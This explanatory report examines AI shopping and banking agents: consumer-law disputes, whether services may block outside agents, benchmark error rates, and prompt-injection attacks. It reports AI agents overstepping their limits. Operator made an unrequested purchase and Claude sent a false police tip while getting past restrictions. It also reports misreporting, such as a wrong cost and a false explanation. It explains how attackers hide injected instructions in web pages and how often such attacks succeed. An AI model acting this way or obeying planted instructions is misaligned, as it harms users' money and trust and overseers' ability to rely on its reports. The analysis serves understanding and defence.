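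The letter also raises a problem that requiring approval for each purchase doesn't solve. American consumer law often relies on companies disclosing their terms and customers agreeing to them. If an agent signs its user up for a free trial that turns into a $20 monthly subscription, the agent may be the only one that has read the terms. The National Consumer Law Center asks how the law will treat disclosure and consent in such cases, and whether courts will recognize AI agents as owing their users a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the user's interest.

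In its discussion of agents, the National Consumer Law Center urges the committee to watch how courts apply existing laws and to ensure that those laws fully cover agents. It doesn't ask for approval for each action or propose a new statute for agents.

Seven months earlier, in a January 2026 white paper, the Consumer Bankers Association took a different view of how far those laws already go. It warned that the limit on a consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers may not apply when an agent exceeds its instructions. Someone who hands a payment card to another person can be liable for what that person buys, and a consumer could likewise be liable for an agent's purchases. The association still concluded that immediate changes to statutes and regulations were unlikely and "may be unnecessary". It suggested private network rules instead, which would bind developers, merchants, marketplaces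 and banks by contract, as card networks' rules do now.

The Consumer Bankers Association is open to some regulation. Its press release, *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI*, mentions a December 2025 letter in which it encouraged members of the same House committee to build on existing frameworks and apply them to companies that aren't banks. Such a change could bring agent providers such as OpenAI and Meta under rules that the association's members already follow.

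The two groups agree on the danger, and the National Consumer Law Center's letter cites the banks' white paper on the risks. They disagree about what should happen if courts decide that a customer has to pay for an agent's mistake. The minimum that the Center demands would then probably require Congress or a regulator to act. The Consumer Bankers Association would first let the industry try to fix the problem by contract.

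The banks' group's account of history gives some support to both views. Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when electronic payments were new, and the association says the Act's limits on consumers' losses gave people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to cards. That favours legal protection at an early stage. The card networks later went further than the law required and promised cardholders no liability for unauthorized transactions, which shows that private rules can be generous. But private rules bind only the companies that accept them. The white paper warns that agents looking for lower costs may pay through newer systems, such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency), which may lack the card networks' protections.

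In September 2026, six banks also called for an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). This record would cover more than an AP2 mandate, which omits the customer's conversation with the agent. It could help a customer whose agent ignored an instruction, or a bank trying to show that the instruction was vague.

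The National Consumer Law Center's letter also discusses automated decisions that companies make about customers. In 2022 a federal regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people because the bank had improperly frozen or closed accounts, largely as a result of an automated fraud-detection system. The errors occurred between 2011 and 2016, long before today's agents, but the system was still acting on customers' accounts in ways no customer would have approved. The National Consumer Law Center argues that when a freeze stops a customer's electronic transfer, the bank should have to investigate it as an error under the 1978 law. When the agent works for the company, a quick way to reverse an action may matter more to the customer than a request for approval, since a company is unlikely to ask a customer it suspects of fraud for permission to freeze the account.

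### Why services want to choose the agents

On 11 November 2026, United (2026) announced that it would restrict outside personal agents on its site and app and through travel agencies. The airline argued that sharing a login with an agent can expose sensitive information, and that the agent may make "unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles". It also noted that federal rules require a person to confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned items, such as explosives.

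The check-in example is a good one because neither a spending limit nor a signed mandate would solve the problem. An agent can tick the box without any information about what is in the suitcase, and the rule exists to make a person think about it. The example supports handing that one step back to the passenger, but it doesn't explain why the passenger's agent shouldn't search for a flight or choose a seat. United has to justify the rest of the ban by its worries about logins and unintended changes. The ban applies to "unauthorized" agents, so the airline can still admit those it approves.

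The service also has to deal with the mistakes of an agent it didn't choose. A passenger whose agent books the wrong day will ring the airline. The Consumer Bankers Association expects bank customers to seek support and compensation from their bank when an agent's payment goes wrong. If agents multiply the number of transactions, it expects inquiries to grow in proportion. Because the service pays for the call centre, and sometimes for the loss, it has a reasonable claim to some say over which agents can act on its customers' accounts.

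Agents also make it harder to know who has logged in. Wurster said Schwab blocks them because it wants "control over authentication and the experience". Banks have long told customers never to share a password, partly because a bank can't distinguish a stranger who has the password from the customer. It can't distinguish an agent with the password from that stranger either. One expert whom American Banker cites wants banks to send all agents through a controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules. This would let a bank identify each agent, give it less power than its user has, and decide which agents get in.

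Mastercard supports a version of this for shops. It is working with OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on what it calls "trusted, merchant-authorized commerce experiences", which it presents as a way to keep merchants "in control of their destiny". Amazon took a stricter position in court against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser can carry out tasks on Amazon's site for a user. Amazon argued that Perplexity's access to its computers broke federal and Californian computer-crime laws. On that view, a customer's consent isn't enough to give an agent access if the service has refused it.

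### Why customers might choose instead

The opposing view is based on the fact that the customer is already allowed to use the account. A person who orders a lamp on Amazon by hand is already using a tool, a web browser. Perplexity's browser does more of the clicking, but the account, the money and the decision to buy still belong to the customer. The federal appeals court in San Francisco accepted a version of this argument when it lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity. It found that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the user does so with Perplexity's tool.

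The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the American Civil Liberties Union and its Northern California branch had filed a brief asking the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law. Jake Karr, a lawyer at the institute, called the ruling a win for "user control" and said that computer-crime laws shouldn't penalize "tools that automate a user's access to their own information". The institute is also concerned about journalists and researchers, who use automated tools to study online platforms. A law that let a platform treat every unwelcome tool as a break-in would threaten that work.

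Karr's argument is about whether a company can use computer-crime law to choose its customers' tools for them. It doesn't depend on AI agents being reliable, and Karr introduced it with "Whatever you think of Perplexity or AI". It leaves open whether the company can forbid agents in its terms of service or block them by technical means. Karr's words about information also fit reading one's own order history better than placing an order, which involves the shop as a party to a sale.

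A practical reason to let customers choose their agent is that the service's own agent is often a poor substitute for an independent one. Amazon's price-watching tool can tell a customer that a lamp has become cheaper on Amazon, while an independent agent can find another shop that sells it for less. If each shop admits only its own agent, the customer has to use a different agent for each shop, and none of them can compare all the shops.

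The National Consumer Law Center leans toward this view on information. It argues that consumers should control their data, including the right to share it, refuse access and revoke permission. It doesn't argue that they should also have the right to let an agent of their choice move money. Someone could therefore accept its principle and still agree in part with Citi's policy, which lets customers share account information with certain providers but bars outside agents from making transactions.

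OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide access for agents, but its public request to shops is modest. In its announcement of ChatGPT Wallet, it asks websites to make sure they don't "inadvertently" block agents, which means fixing fraud filters that mistake genuine buyers for bots. In that request, OpenAI doesn't deny that shops may block agents on purpose.

### Companies that take both sides

Amazon's two positions are harder to reconcile if the principle is safety than if it is Amazon's right to decide what happens in its shop. A tool that buys when a price drops can misread what its user wanted, just as an outside agent can. Amazon has some reason to trust its own tool more, because it knows how the tool works, sees every order and can correct mistakes itself. That would justify stricter requirements for outside agents, such as proof of identity and a lower spending limit, but it is a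 weaker reason to refuse an agent that asks for approval every time.

Banks have similar conflicts. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own cash sweep, Smart Cash, and that Schwab is introducing a tool called Charley, while both block outside agents from moving money. A sweep automatically moves idle money to where it can earn more. Albu reports that banks have told regulators that outside agents might sweep deposits to other institutions. A customer with $20,000 earning nothing would gain $800 a year from an account that paid 4%, and the bank would lose a cheap source of money to lend.

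That conflict of interest makes a bank's refusal weak evidence of how risky agents are, because the bank would have a reason to refuse even a very safe one. It doesn't make the security concerns false, since a stolen login is dangerous whatever the bank earns on deposits. A bank would make a more convincing case if it blocked agents from paying strangers but let them move money between a customer's own accounts at different banks.

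### The questions behind both disputes

Much of the first dispute depends on how often agents make mistakes. Suppose an agent places 100 orders a year, a wrong order costs the customer $40, and checking each order before approving it takes 30 seconds, or 50 minutes a year in total. If the agent gets one order wrong and the customer has an even chance of noticing each mistake, approval saves $20 a year on average, and many people would rather have the 50 minutes. If the agent gets ten wrong, approval saves $200. Someone from OpenAI and someone from a bank could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they disagreed only about the error rate.

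The calculation also depends on whether customers check what they approve. If they press "approve" out of habit, approval saves nothing, however often the agent makes mistakes, and it may leave them worse off in a dispute because there is a record of their agreement. Spending limits would then have to prevent the losses that approval was supposed to prevent.

An agent's honest mistake usually affects one customer, but an attacker who hides an instruction on a popular product page might manipulate every agent that reads it. If 10,000 customers had each given their agent a limit of $100, one successful attack could cost them $1 million in total without exceeding any customer's limit. Each customer might be able to bear a $100 loss, but the total could be a serious problem for a bank or a card network.

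The question of who bears the losses connects the two disputes. If the law or a network's rules made banks refund agents' mistakes, customers would have less to fear from standing permission and less reason to check each order. Banks would then have a stronger claim to choose which agents they dealt with. Customers could fairly argue that the choice was theirs if they bore the losses themselves. It is legally uncertain whether a purchase that goes beyond the customer's instructions counts as an unauthorized transaction, since the customer willingly gave the agent the means to pay.

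Both disputes also depend on whose interests the agent serves. The National Consumer Law Center warns of agents' "divided loyalties". An agent provider that earned more from some sellers than others could steer purchases towards them, and a customer who had given standing permission would have fewer chances to notice. Letting the service choose the agent doesn't remove the problem, because a shop has a reason to make its own agent favour what it sells.

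Rights of access are mainly for courts and legislatures to decide. The Perplexity ruling was preliminary and concerned computer-crime law. A service that loses a computer-crime claim may still be able to close the accounts of customers who break its terms, or to block agents it can recognize. If it can lawfully do either, a customer's right to choose an agent means little in practice.

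## How often agents take the wrong action by mistake

Whether approving every order is worth a customer's time depends largely on how often agents get orders wrong. Researchers mostly estimate error rates with tests in simulated shops, airlines and banks. Depending on the test, the best models now fail from one task in a hundred to about one in two. These failures happen without anyone trying to mislead the agents.

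### Tests of companies' agents

The best-known test is *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"), which measures how well a company's agent follows the company's rules while changing customers' orders and flights. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) developed it at Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. The test uses an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline, each with a customer database, a written policy and commands for reading or changing the records. A second language model plays the customer.

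In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and also swap a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent can't do both. It has to tell the customer that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then process only the return. Software compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent mentioned both figures, so an agent that processes the exchange instead fails.

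In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. Removing the written policy lowered its shop score by only about four points, but in a similar comparison its airline score fell from 33% to 11%. In the shop, then, GPT-4o had mostly relied on common sense that happened to agree with the rules. An agent like that can seem to follow a policy until a case depends on an unusual rule.

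In June 2025 Sierra released a successor, τ²-bench, which added a phone company whose customers have to carry out some steps themselves. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that each task requires the agent either to make the right change or to refuse, so an agent that grants every request does badly. A third version followed in March 2026, with a bank, spoken conversations and corrections to older tasks. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the corrections dealt with ambiguous tasks and wrong official answers, and many came from outside audits. Flaws in the test therefore caused some of the failures in older results.

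The best models now do well on the three older subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 completes 91.9% of the retail tasks, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), and 99.3% of the telecom tasks, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. The airline tasks are still harder, and the top score on the *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* is 79.9%, by Claude Fable 5. Small differences between these scores mean little because testers use different versions and set-ups. Researchers at Princeton University removed one agent's results from their own leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, after finding that the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test.

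The banking test is the hardest of the written tests. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave agents roughly 700 documents to search instead of a single policy. A typical task draws on about 19 of them and takes nine or ten commands, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The agent has to notice that the two policies interact, handle the requests in the right order, and later refuse a claim that contradicts the rules.

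The best model at the March launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the bank's tasks on the first try. By about September, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* with 51.3%, about twice the best score at launch. When Sierra gave the agents the right documents at launch, the best score rose only to about 40%, so most failures came from misapplying the rules rather than failing to find the documents.

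Agents that talk to customers by phone do worse than those that write. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice agent completed 67% of tasks in April 2026, up from 30% in August 2025, while the best text models reached about 85%. A voice agent can mishear one letter of a confirmation code and fail to identify the customer.

If an agent scores 80% on the airline tasks, the fifth it fails can include mistakes other than booking the wrong flight. An agent also fails a task if it changes nothing when it should have acted, or leaves out a tracking number the customer asked for. It can also pass a task while breaching policy. If it processes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, the database ends up the same as if it had asked. *CXBench* (2026), a test for regulated customer service, scores the procedure separately from the outcome for this reason.

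### Tests of shopping agents

A customer's agent, by contrast, has to understand what its user wants and find the right product among many, with no one policy to guide it.

*WebMall* (2025) tests how well agents compare offers across several simulated shops, and its results now include GPT-5.4. The best agents completed fewer than 65% of the tasks that involved finding the cheapest offer or working from a vague description, which are two of the main reasons to use a shopping agent.

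In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a test of conversational shopping assistants, a specially trained agent succeeded on 91% of requests for one clearly described item, compared with 65% for the model it was built on. The trained agent's success rate fell to 76% when the customer wanted several things at once, and to 75% when a request overrode an earlier preference.

Both tests mostly concern choosing the right product, which happens before payment. Other tests include the checkout, with tasks such as buying three of a product or a pair of black shoes in size 8. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) uses 45 such tasks, though its purpose is to study shop pages designed to mislead.

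Agents make some mistakes because shops' websites are unclear. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) examined four merchants' websites in detail and found that every one left either the total price or a refund term unclear. In a wider check of 330 merchants, only about a third published enough information for a ranked score, and those most often left out the full price with all charges. An agent with a limit of $150 can't reliably stay under it if the shop doesn't show the delivery charge until the last page. A better model would help less here than a clearer page or a payment token that blocks charges over the limit.

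### What a 95% success rate means over many tasks

Suppose an agent gets each task right 95% of the time, and that each result is independent of the others. The chance that twenty tasks all go right is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

A customer who gave the agent twenty tasks would probably see at least one go wrong. If the success rate per task were 99%, the chance that all twenty would go right would rise to 82%, and at 99.9% it would rise to 98%. Small improvements to an already high success rate therefore matter a great deal to someone who uses an agent every day.

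Yao and colleagues proposed measuring this kind of reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four attempts contain only successes, so its pass^4 on that task is 15/70, or 21%. The published score is the average over all tasks.

These scores show that errors are not independent. GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the bank's tasks on a single attempt. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed about 2% of the tasks on all four attempts, but Sierra measured 20.6%. The model could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The newest models follow the same pattern in office work. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, which tests data analysis, no model scores above 71.3% on a single attempt. If errors were independent, no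 model would succeed on all five attempts at more than about 18% of tasks, but GPT-6.2 Astra does so on 62.5%.

The same average error rate can affect customers very differently depending on whether the errors are clustered. If 100 customers each give an agent 20 tasks and it gets 5% wrong, 100 of the 2,000 tasks fail. If the errors are independent, about 36 customers see none and hardly anyone sees more than three. But the same 100 errors could all come from orders to a pickup point, which the agent always gets wrong. If five customers place only such orders and nobody else places any, those five have all 20 tasks fail and the other 95 see no errors.

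The 36% figure still holds for a customer whose twenty tasks are a random mix, but most people's tasks aren't random, because they buy the same things from the same shops. A household can learn a lot from watching an agent's first two paper towel orders, since an agent that gets them right will probably get the third right too. A new pack size or a redesigned page can still cause an error, and every customer whose agent uses the same model may then get the same wrong order in the same week. A company that runs one agent for all its customers can't count on such errors to average out, though it can fix them all at once when it finds the cause.

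Researchers disagree somewhat about whether agents are becoming more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their measure of reliability includes whether an agent can handle a rephrased request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". They measure consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

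Sierra's later results are more encouraging. On the banking test, GPT-5.2's score fell from 25.5% on one attempt to 9.3% over four, just over a third of its original score, while GPT-5.5 kept more than half. These results cover one test and two models from one company, but they suggest that the February finding may already be out of date for the newest models.

### Three incidents

On 7 February 2025, OpenAI's Operator, acting as a customer's agent, bought a dozen eggs without being told to. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, had asked it to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered, according to his article, republished by the NZ Herald. He logged Operator in to his grocery accounts, which let it use the cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then went to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, service and priority fees,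 a bag charge and a $3 tip brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database. Operator reported the cost to Fowler as $19.68.

Operator was supposed to ask before any purchase, and OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short of its safeguards. Operator was an early product, so the incident is weak evidence of how often today's models buy without asking. It more clearly shows a weakness in the design, which relied on Operator itself to stop and ask. ChatGPT Wallet removes that weakness by issuing a card number only after approval, but not for cards saved at the shop, like the one Operator used.

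Agents still add items nobody asked for. In November 2026, Matt Smith, an investor, received 72 eggs after giving his agent a photo of a shopping list. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reported that the agent had put four cartons of 18 in the basket and Smith had completed the checkout himself. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith replied that there was no such line, it said it had added them "without any reason". The loss was presumably small, but the agent's first explanation was wrong, which is a reason for caution when using an agent's explanations to investigate its mistakes.

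The third incident happened during a test and involved no customer or purchase. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about seeing someone nearby. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip, dated 18 July, as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

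Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October along with other cases, and described the real-world impact as minimal. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its monitoring. Some of the other cases are more similar to shopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a category in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, which a person would usually understand as a refusal.

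The police tip shows the weakness of listing forbidden actions. A customer who tells an agent not to buy anything hasn't told it not to cancel an order, accept a changed fare or send the shop a complaint. A list of allowed actions, with everything else blocked, would have stopped the tip even though nobody had foreseen it.

### Which mistakes can be undone

Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent filled in a command wrongly or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it made the wrong kind of change, usually because it had misunderstood a rule, and in 19% it left part of the request undone. Those figures date from 2024. Sierra found that many stronger models instead carry out the right actions at the bank but then add extras meant to help, without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a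 new card.

| Mistake | Example | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item or amount | The agent exchanges a lamp for one with the wrong power source | Usually, by returning it; often not for food or a non-refundable ticket |
| Missed condition | The customer wants a new address on every order, and the agent changes only one | Easily, until the other parcels leave |
| Action never requested | Operator buys eggs when asked only for prices | Often, if the customer notices before dispatch |
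| Breach of company policy | The agent changes a basic economy flight that the airline's rules don't allow it to change | The airline can restore the booking, unless it has sold the old seat |
| False report | Operator gives the cost as $19.68 instead of $31.43 | Easily corrected, but other deadlines may have passed |

A false report is the only mistake in the table that changes nothing on the account, but it can make any of the others worse. If an agent says it has cancelled a subscription when it hasn't, the customer stops checking. A month later the company takes another payment, and the customer has to dispute a charge they could have prevented in a minute.

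The same action can be easy or impossible to reverse depending on when someone notices. An airline can undo a mistaken cancellation within minutes if the seat is still free, but by evening the only remaining seats may cost $400 more. An agent that works while its user sleeps therefore needs to report its actions promptly as well as have a way to reverse them, and it should preferably use options such as free cancellation.

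Mistaken disclosures of private information are the hardest errors to undo, because a refund can't fix them as it can a bad purchase. Landymore also mentions a man who said that Meta's Muse had given his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge, and that they came to his home.

### Whether people make fewer mistakes

People order the wrong size, forget to cancel free trials and book flights for the wrong month. Call-centre staff also misread policies. An agent error rate of 5% might be an improvement if the people agents replace make mistakes more often than that.

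Yao and colleagues compared models with one another, not with trained staff, so their tests can't show whether agents make more mistakes than staff do. A fair comparison would give the same tasks, policy and computer system to employees who do the job every day. A customer's own agent should instead be compared with the customer shopping alone, who knows what they want but may be tired or in a hurry.

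For real purchases, the most useful figure would be how often customers return or dispute orders placed by agents, compared with similar orders they placed themselves. Simulated shops can't provide it, because nobody receives the goods. *Get In, Decide, Prove* also leaves to future data the question of whether unclear terms on shops' websites lead to failed purchases and disputes. A survey reported by Walk-Morris (2026) in *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* comes a little closer, since some shoppers regretted following an AI's advice on what to buy. But people also regret purchases that a friend recommended, and these shoppers had made the final decision themselves.

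In some respects, an agent may already shop more carefully than a person. Fowler also asked Operator to find him a cheaper internet plan. It first misread a $13 monthly discount as the monthly price. When he asked for the full cost, it gave the right total and pointed out a $16 price rise after an introductory period, which many people would have missed in the small print.

A person asked to find out what eggs cost, though, would hardly ever buy some by mistake. Comparing averages hides this difference in the kind of mistake, as well as how much each mistake costs. Suppose a customer gets five orders in 100 wrong and each costs $10 to send back, or $50 in total. An agent might get only one in 100 wrong, but if that one is a nonrefundable $2,000 holiday, the customer loses forty times as much. Rabanser and colleagues leave the severity of errors out of their overall score for a similar reason,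 since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could still do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

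## Whether outsiders can turn an agent against its user

No one was trying to cause the errors in simulated shops and banks. On the open web, a customer's agent also reads product pages, reviews and emails written by strangers, some of whom want to steal the user's money. In tests published in 2026, attackers' success rates ranged from zero to 95%. Much of that variation depends on how many tries the attacker gets and whether the attacker can learn from each failure.

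### Why a model can follow a stranger's instructions

A language model works from a single sequence of text. When a customer asks an agent to find a kettle for under $50, the sequence starts with the agent provider's instructions and the customer's request. When the agent opens a shop's page, its software adds the page's text to the same sequence. The model then works out its next step from the whole sequence.

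Labels mark the source of each part of the model's input, and training teaches the model to give the customer's words priority over a web page's. But no rule in the software guarantees that it will. Databases once had a similar weakness: attackers could type commands into a website's forms, and the database would run them. Programmers solved that by sending commands and data separately. A language model is harder to fix because it has to interpret a page to be useful, and legitimate pages are full of instructions, such as those telling shoppers to choose a colour before adding a kettle to the basket.

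In prompt injection, an attacker adds their own instruction to content the agent reads. The attacker can hide it from people, for instance by making the text the same colour as the background, while the agent still reads it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI compares the problem to scams on the web and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

A successful attack on a chatbot that can only answer questions produces a bad answer. An agent with access to email could forward private messages to the attacker, and one with a payment card could buy things for the attacker. A changed delivery address may be the hardest attack to notice. No money moves when the address changes, so a control that covers only purchases doesn't stop it, and the customer's next order goes to the thief even if the customer places it by hand. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection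 attacks* (2025) acknowledges that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it becomes more helpful.

### How often attacks succeed

According to Willison (2025), Anthropic reported in August 2025 that 23.6% of attacks across 123 test cases succeeded against its browser agent before it had safeguards. Anthropic later reported a 1% attack success rate for an improved version, tested against an attacker that combined and adapted several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described even the 1% rate as a meaningful risk.

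Repeated attempts raise these figures sharply. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, whose strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time, and that repeated attempts help attackers mainly where it has a weakness.

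Newer models resist these attacks much better. In February 2026, attackers succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer through the screen, and 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat. Safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported two successes in 2,800 attempts against that model when it controlled a computer the same way, by an attacker that Gray Swan had tuned to the test scenarios. The tests may differ in their details, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it.

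The choice of agent also matters. Gray Swan compared models from different companies using 1,804 attacks, some of which try to cause unwanted payments. Given up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Against most of the others, they succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. These rates also depend heavily on which attacks a test includes. The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate against Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version of the test, and the rate was 4.8% after Gray Swan added 670 attacks and changed some conditions.

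Ordinary unreliability doesn't explain these failures. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested two browser agents on the same shopping tasks with and without planted instructions, and one measure of failure was 16 to 27 percentage points higher with the planted instructions.

Three sets of tests from 2026 appear to conflict on how safe browsing is. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) used attacks written by hand. Anthropic's browser test used attacks that professional testers had developed against an older Claude model. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with instructions found on real websites, then had software rewrite each one after every failure, based on the agent's response.

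| Test | Model | Attempts | Did the attack adapt to the model? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saban | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 140 in total | No | None |
| Anthropic, extra safeguards off | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | No | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios |
| Anthropic, extra safeguards on | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | No | None |
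| Chen and colleagues, original text | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 on each of 1,024 tasks | No | 2.05% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, rewritten text | Claude Sonnet 5 | Up to 64 on each task | Yes | 30.66% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, original text | GPT-5.5 | 1 on each of 1,024 tasks | No | 0.49% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, rewritten text | GPT-5.5 | Up to 64 on each task | Yes | 65.23% of tasks |

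Zero successes in 140 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. Saban argues that the high rates in earlier papers, from 42% to 98%, come mostly from retired models and from attack text that software had optimized. Chen and colleagues' results support the point about optimized text, but also show that such text still works on fairly recent models. Rewriting the attack text raised the success rate to between 79% and 95% against the five other models they tested.

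Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful even if it only changed the agent's answer, such as which product it recommended. When the attacker's goal was to change something in an application, the attack success rate fell from 40.57% to 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and from 81.43% to 28.52% for GPT-5.5. Steering a shopper towards a bad product is therefore easier than making the agent change an account. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes its own browser agent. They ran the models in their own test environment, so the results don't measure the protection that Anthropic's or OpenAI's products add.

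Anthropic considers tests with many attempts harsher than real life, because a criminal usually doesn't know how the target's agent is set up and risks detection with every try. That is a fair point about an agent inside a company, but anyone can subscribe to a consumer agent. A criminal could test attacks on their own copy, fail 60 times, and publish only the one that works, so each victim's agent would face just one attempt. The single-attempt figures are therefore a better estimate of the risk from careless attackers than from patient ones.

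### What a low rate means across millions of users

Suppose five million people use a shopping agent, each agent meets one malicious page a month, and the attack works one time in a thousand:

5,000,000 × 0.001 = 5,000 hijacked agents a month

If each successful attack loses the user $80, the attackers take $400,000 a month. The average user loses eight cents, and 99.9% of users notice nothing wrong in a given month. An agent can therefore seem safe to nearly everyone who uses it and still be profitable for criminals to attack.

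The estimate depends heavily on how often users meet malicious pages. If only one user in a hundred meets one each month, the same success rate produces 50 hijacked agents and a loss of $4,000. We can't tell from Chen and colleagues' collection which assumption is closer. They found working injections on about 58,000 of 1.09 million pages, but Perplexity's software had already picked out all 1.09 million as suspicious, so they don't represent everything its agent read.

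Like an agent's ordinary mistakes, these failures may affect many customers at once. If only one attack in a thousand works, that attack could still fool almost every copy of the model and affect everyone whose agent visited the page before the provider fixed the weakness.

### Attempts and losses outside the laboratory

Criminals are already trying to turn agents against their users. Between September 2025 and September 2026, Chen and colleagues gathered more than 32,000 examples of these attacks from live websites, including fake policy updates and fake requests for verification. The attacks as originally written succeeded on no more than 4% of tasks with any of the seven models. The security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Cryptocurrency suits thieves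 because the victim has no card issuer to ask for a chargeback. A group of global banks has also warned that shopping agents could expose card details (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case of a shopper losing money because a web page hijacked their agent. This is somewhat reassuring, but ChatGPT Wallet is less than a month old, and such a theft could be hard to recognize on a card statement.

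Fake shops are a more immediate problem, and scammers can use them without prompt injection. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported ahead of Black Friday in 2026 that AI assistants were steering people to shops that scammers had built with AI. Scammers can set any price, so an agent asked for the cheapest kettle may buy it from a scammer who never intends to send it. Training the agent to ignore strangers' instructions wouldn't help, because it has only followed its user's request. It would need to check whether the shop is real, for instance by looking at how long it has traded and whether it has independent reviews. A payment token can cap the customer's loss, but it doesn't show whether the shop will deliver.

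People fall for fake shops too. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission figures that American Banker cites. An agent that checked every shop's history could avoid more fakes than its user would, though it would miss the same ones for every user.

### Talking a company's agent into a refund

When an agent works for a company, the attacker may be a customer, who can open a new chat whenever a false story fails to win a refund. If the agent accepted 2% of such stories and each chat were independent, a customer who opened 50 chats would have a 64% chance of getting at least one refund. The language model may have no record of the earlier chats, but a shop can prevent much of this with software that counts claims by customer, card and address.

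Tests of prompt injection are a poor guide to whether customers can talk a shop's agent into refunds, because they measure whether a model ignores third parties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. Yet in tests of coding and computer use, without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. Those requests weren't about refunds. Good public figures on refunds that customers have talked agents into are lacking, and shops have little reason to publish them.

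Outsiders can also plant text in the records a company's agent reads. Reco, a security company, tested a Claude Fable model as a Salesforce sales agent and put a fake internal note in a potential customer's record. Although its instructions were to treat such records only as data, the model followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals. One success in a vendor's demonstration is little evidence of how often such attacks work. The result still matters for any shop whose agent reads delivery notes or reviews, because a stranger's text could affect how the agent handles someone else's account.

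### Criminals who pose as agents

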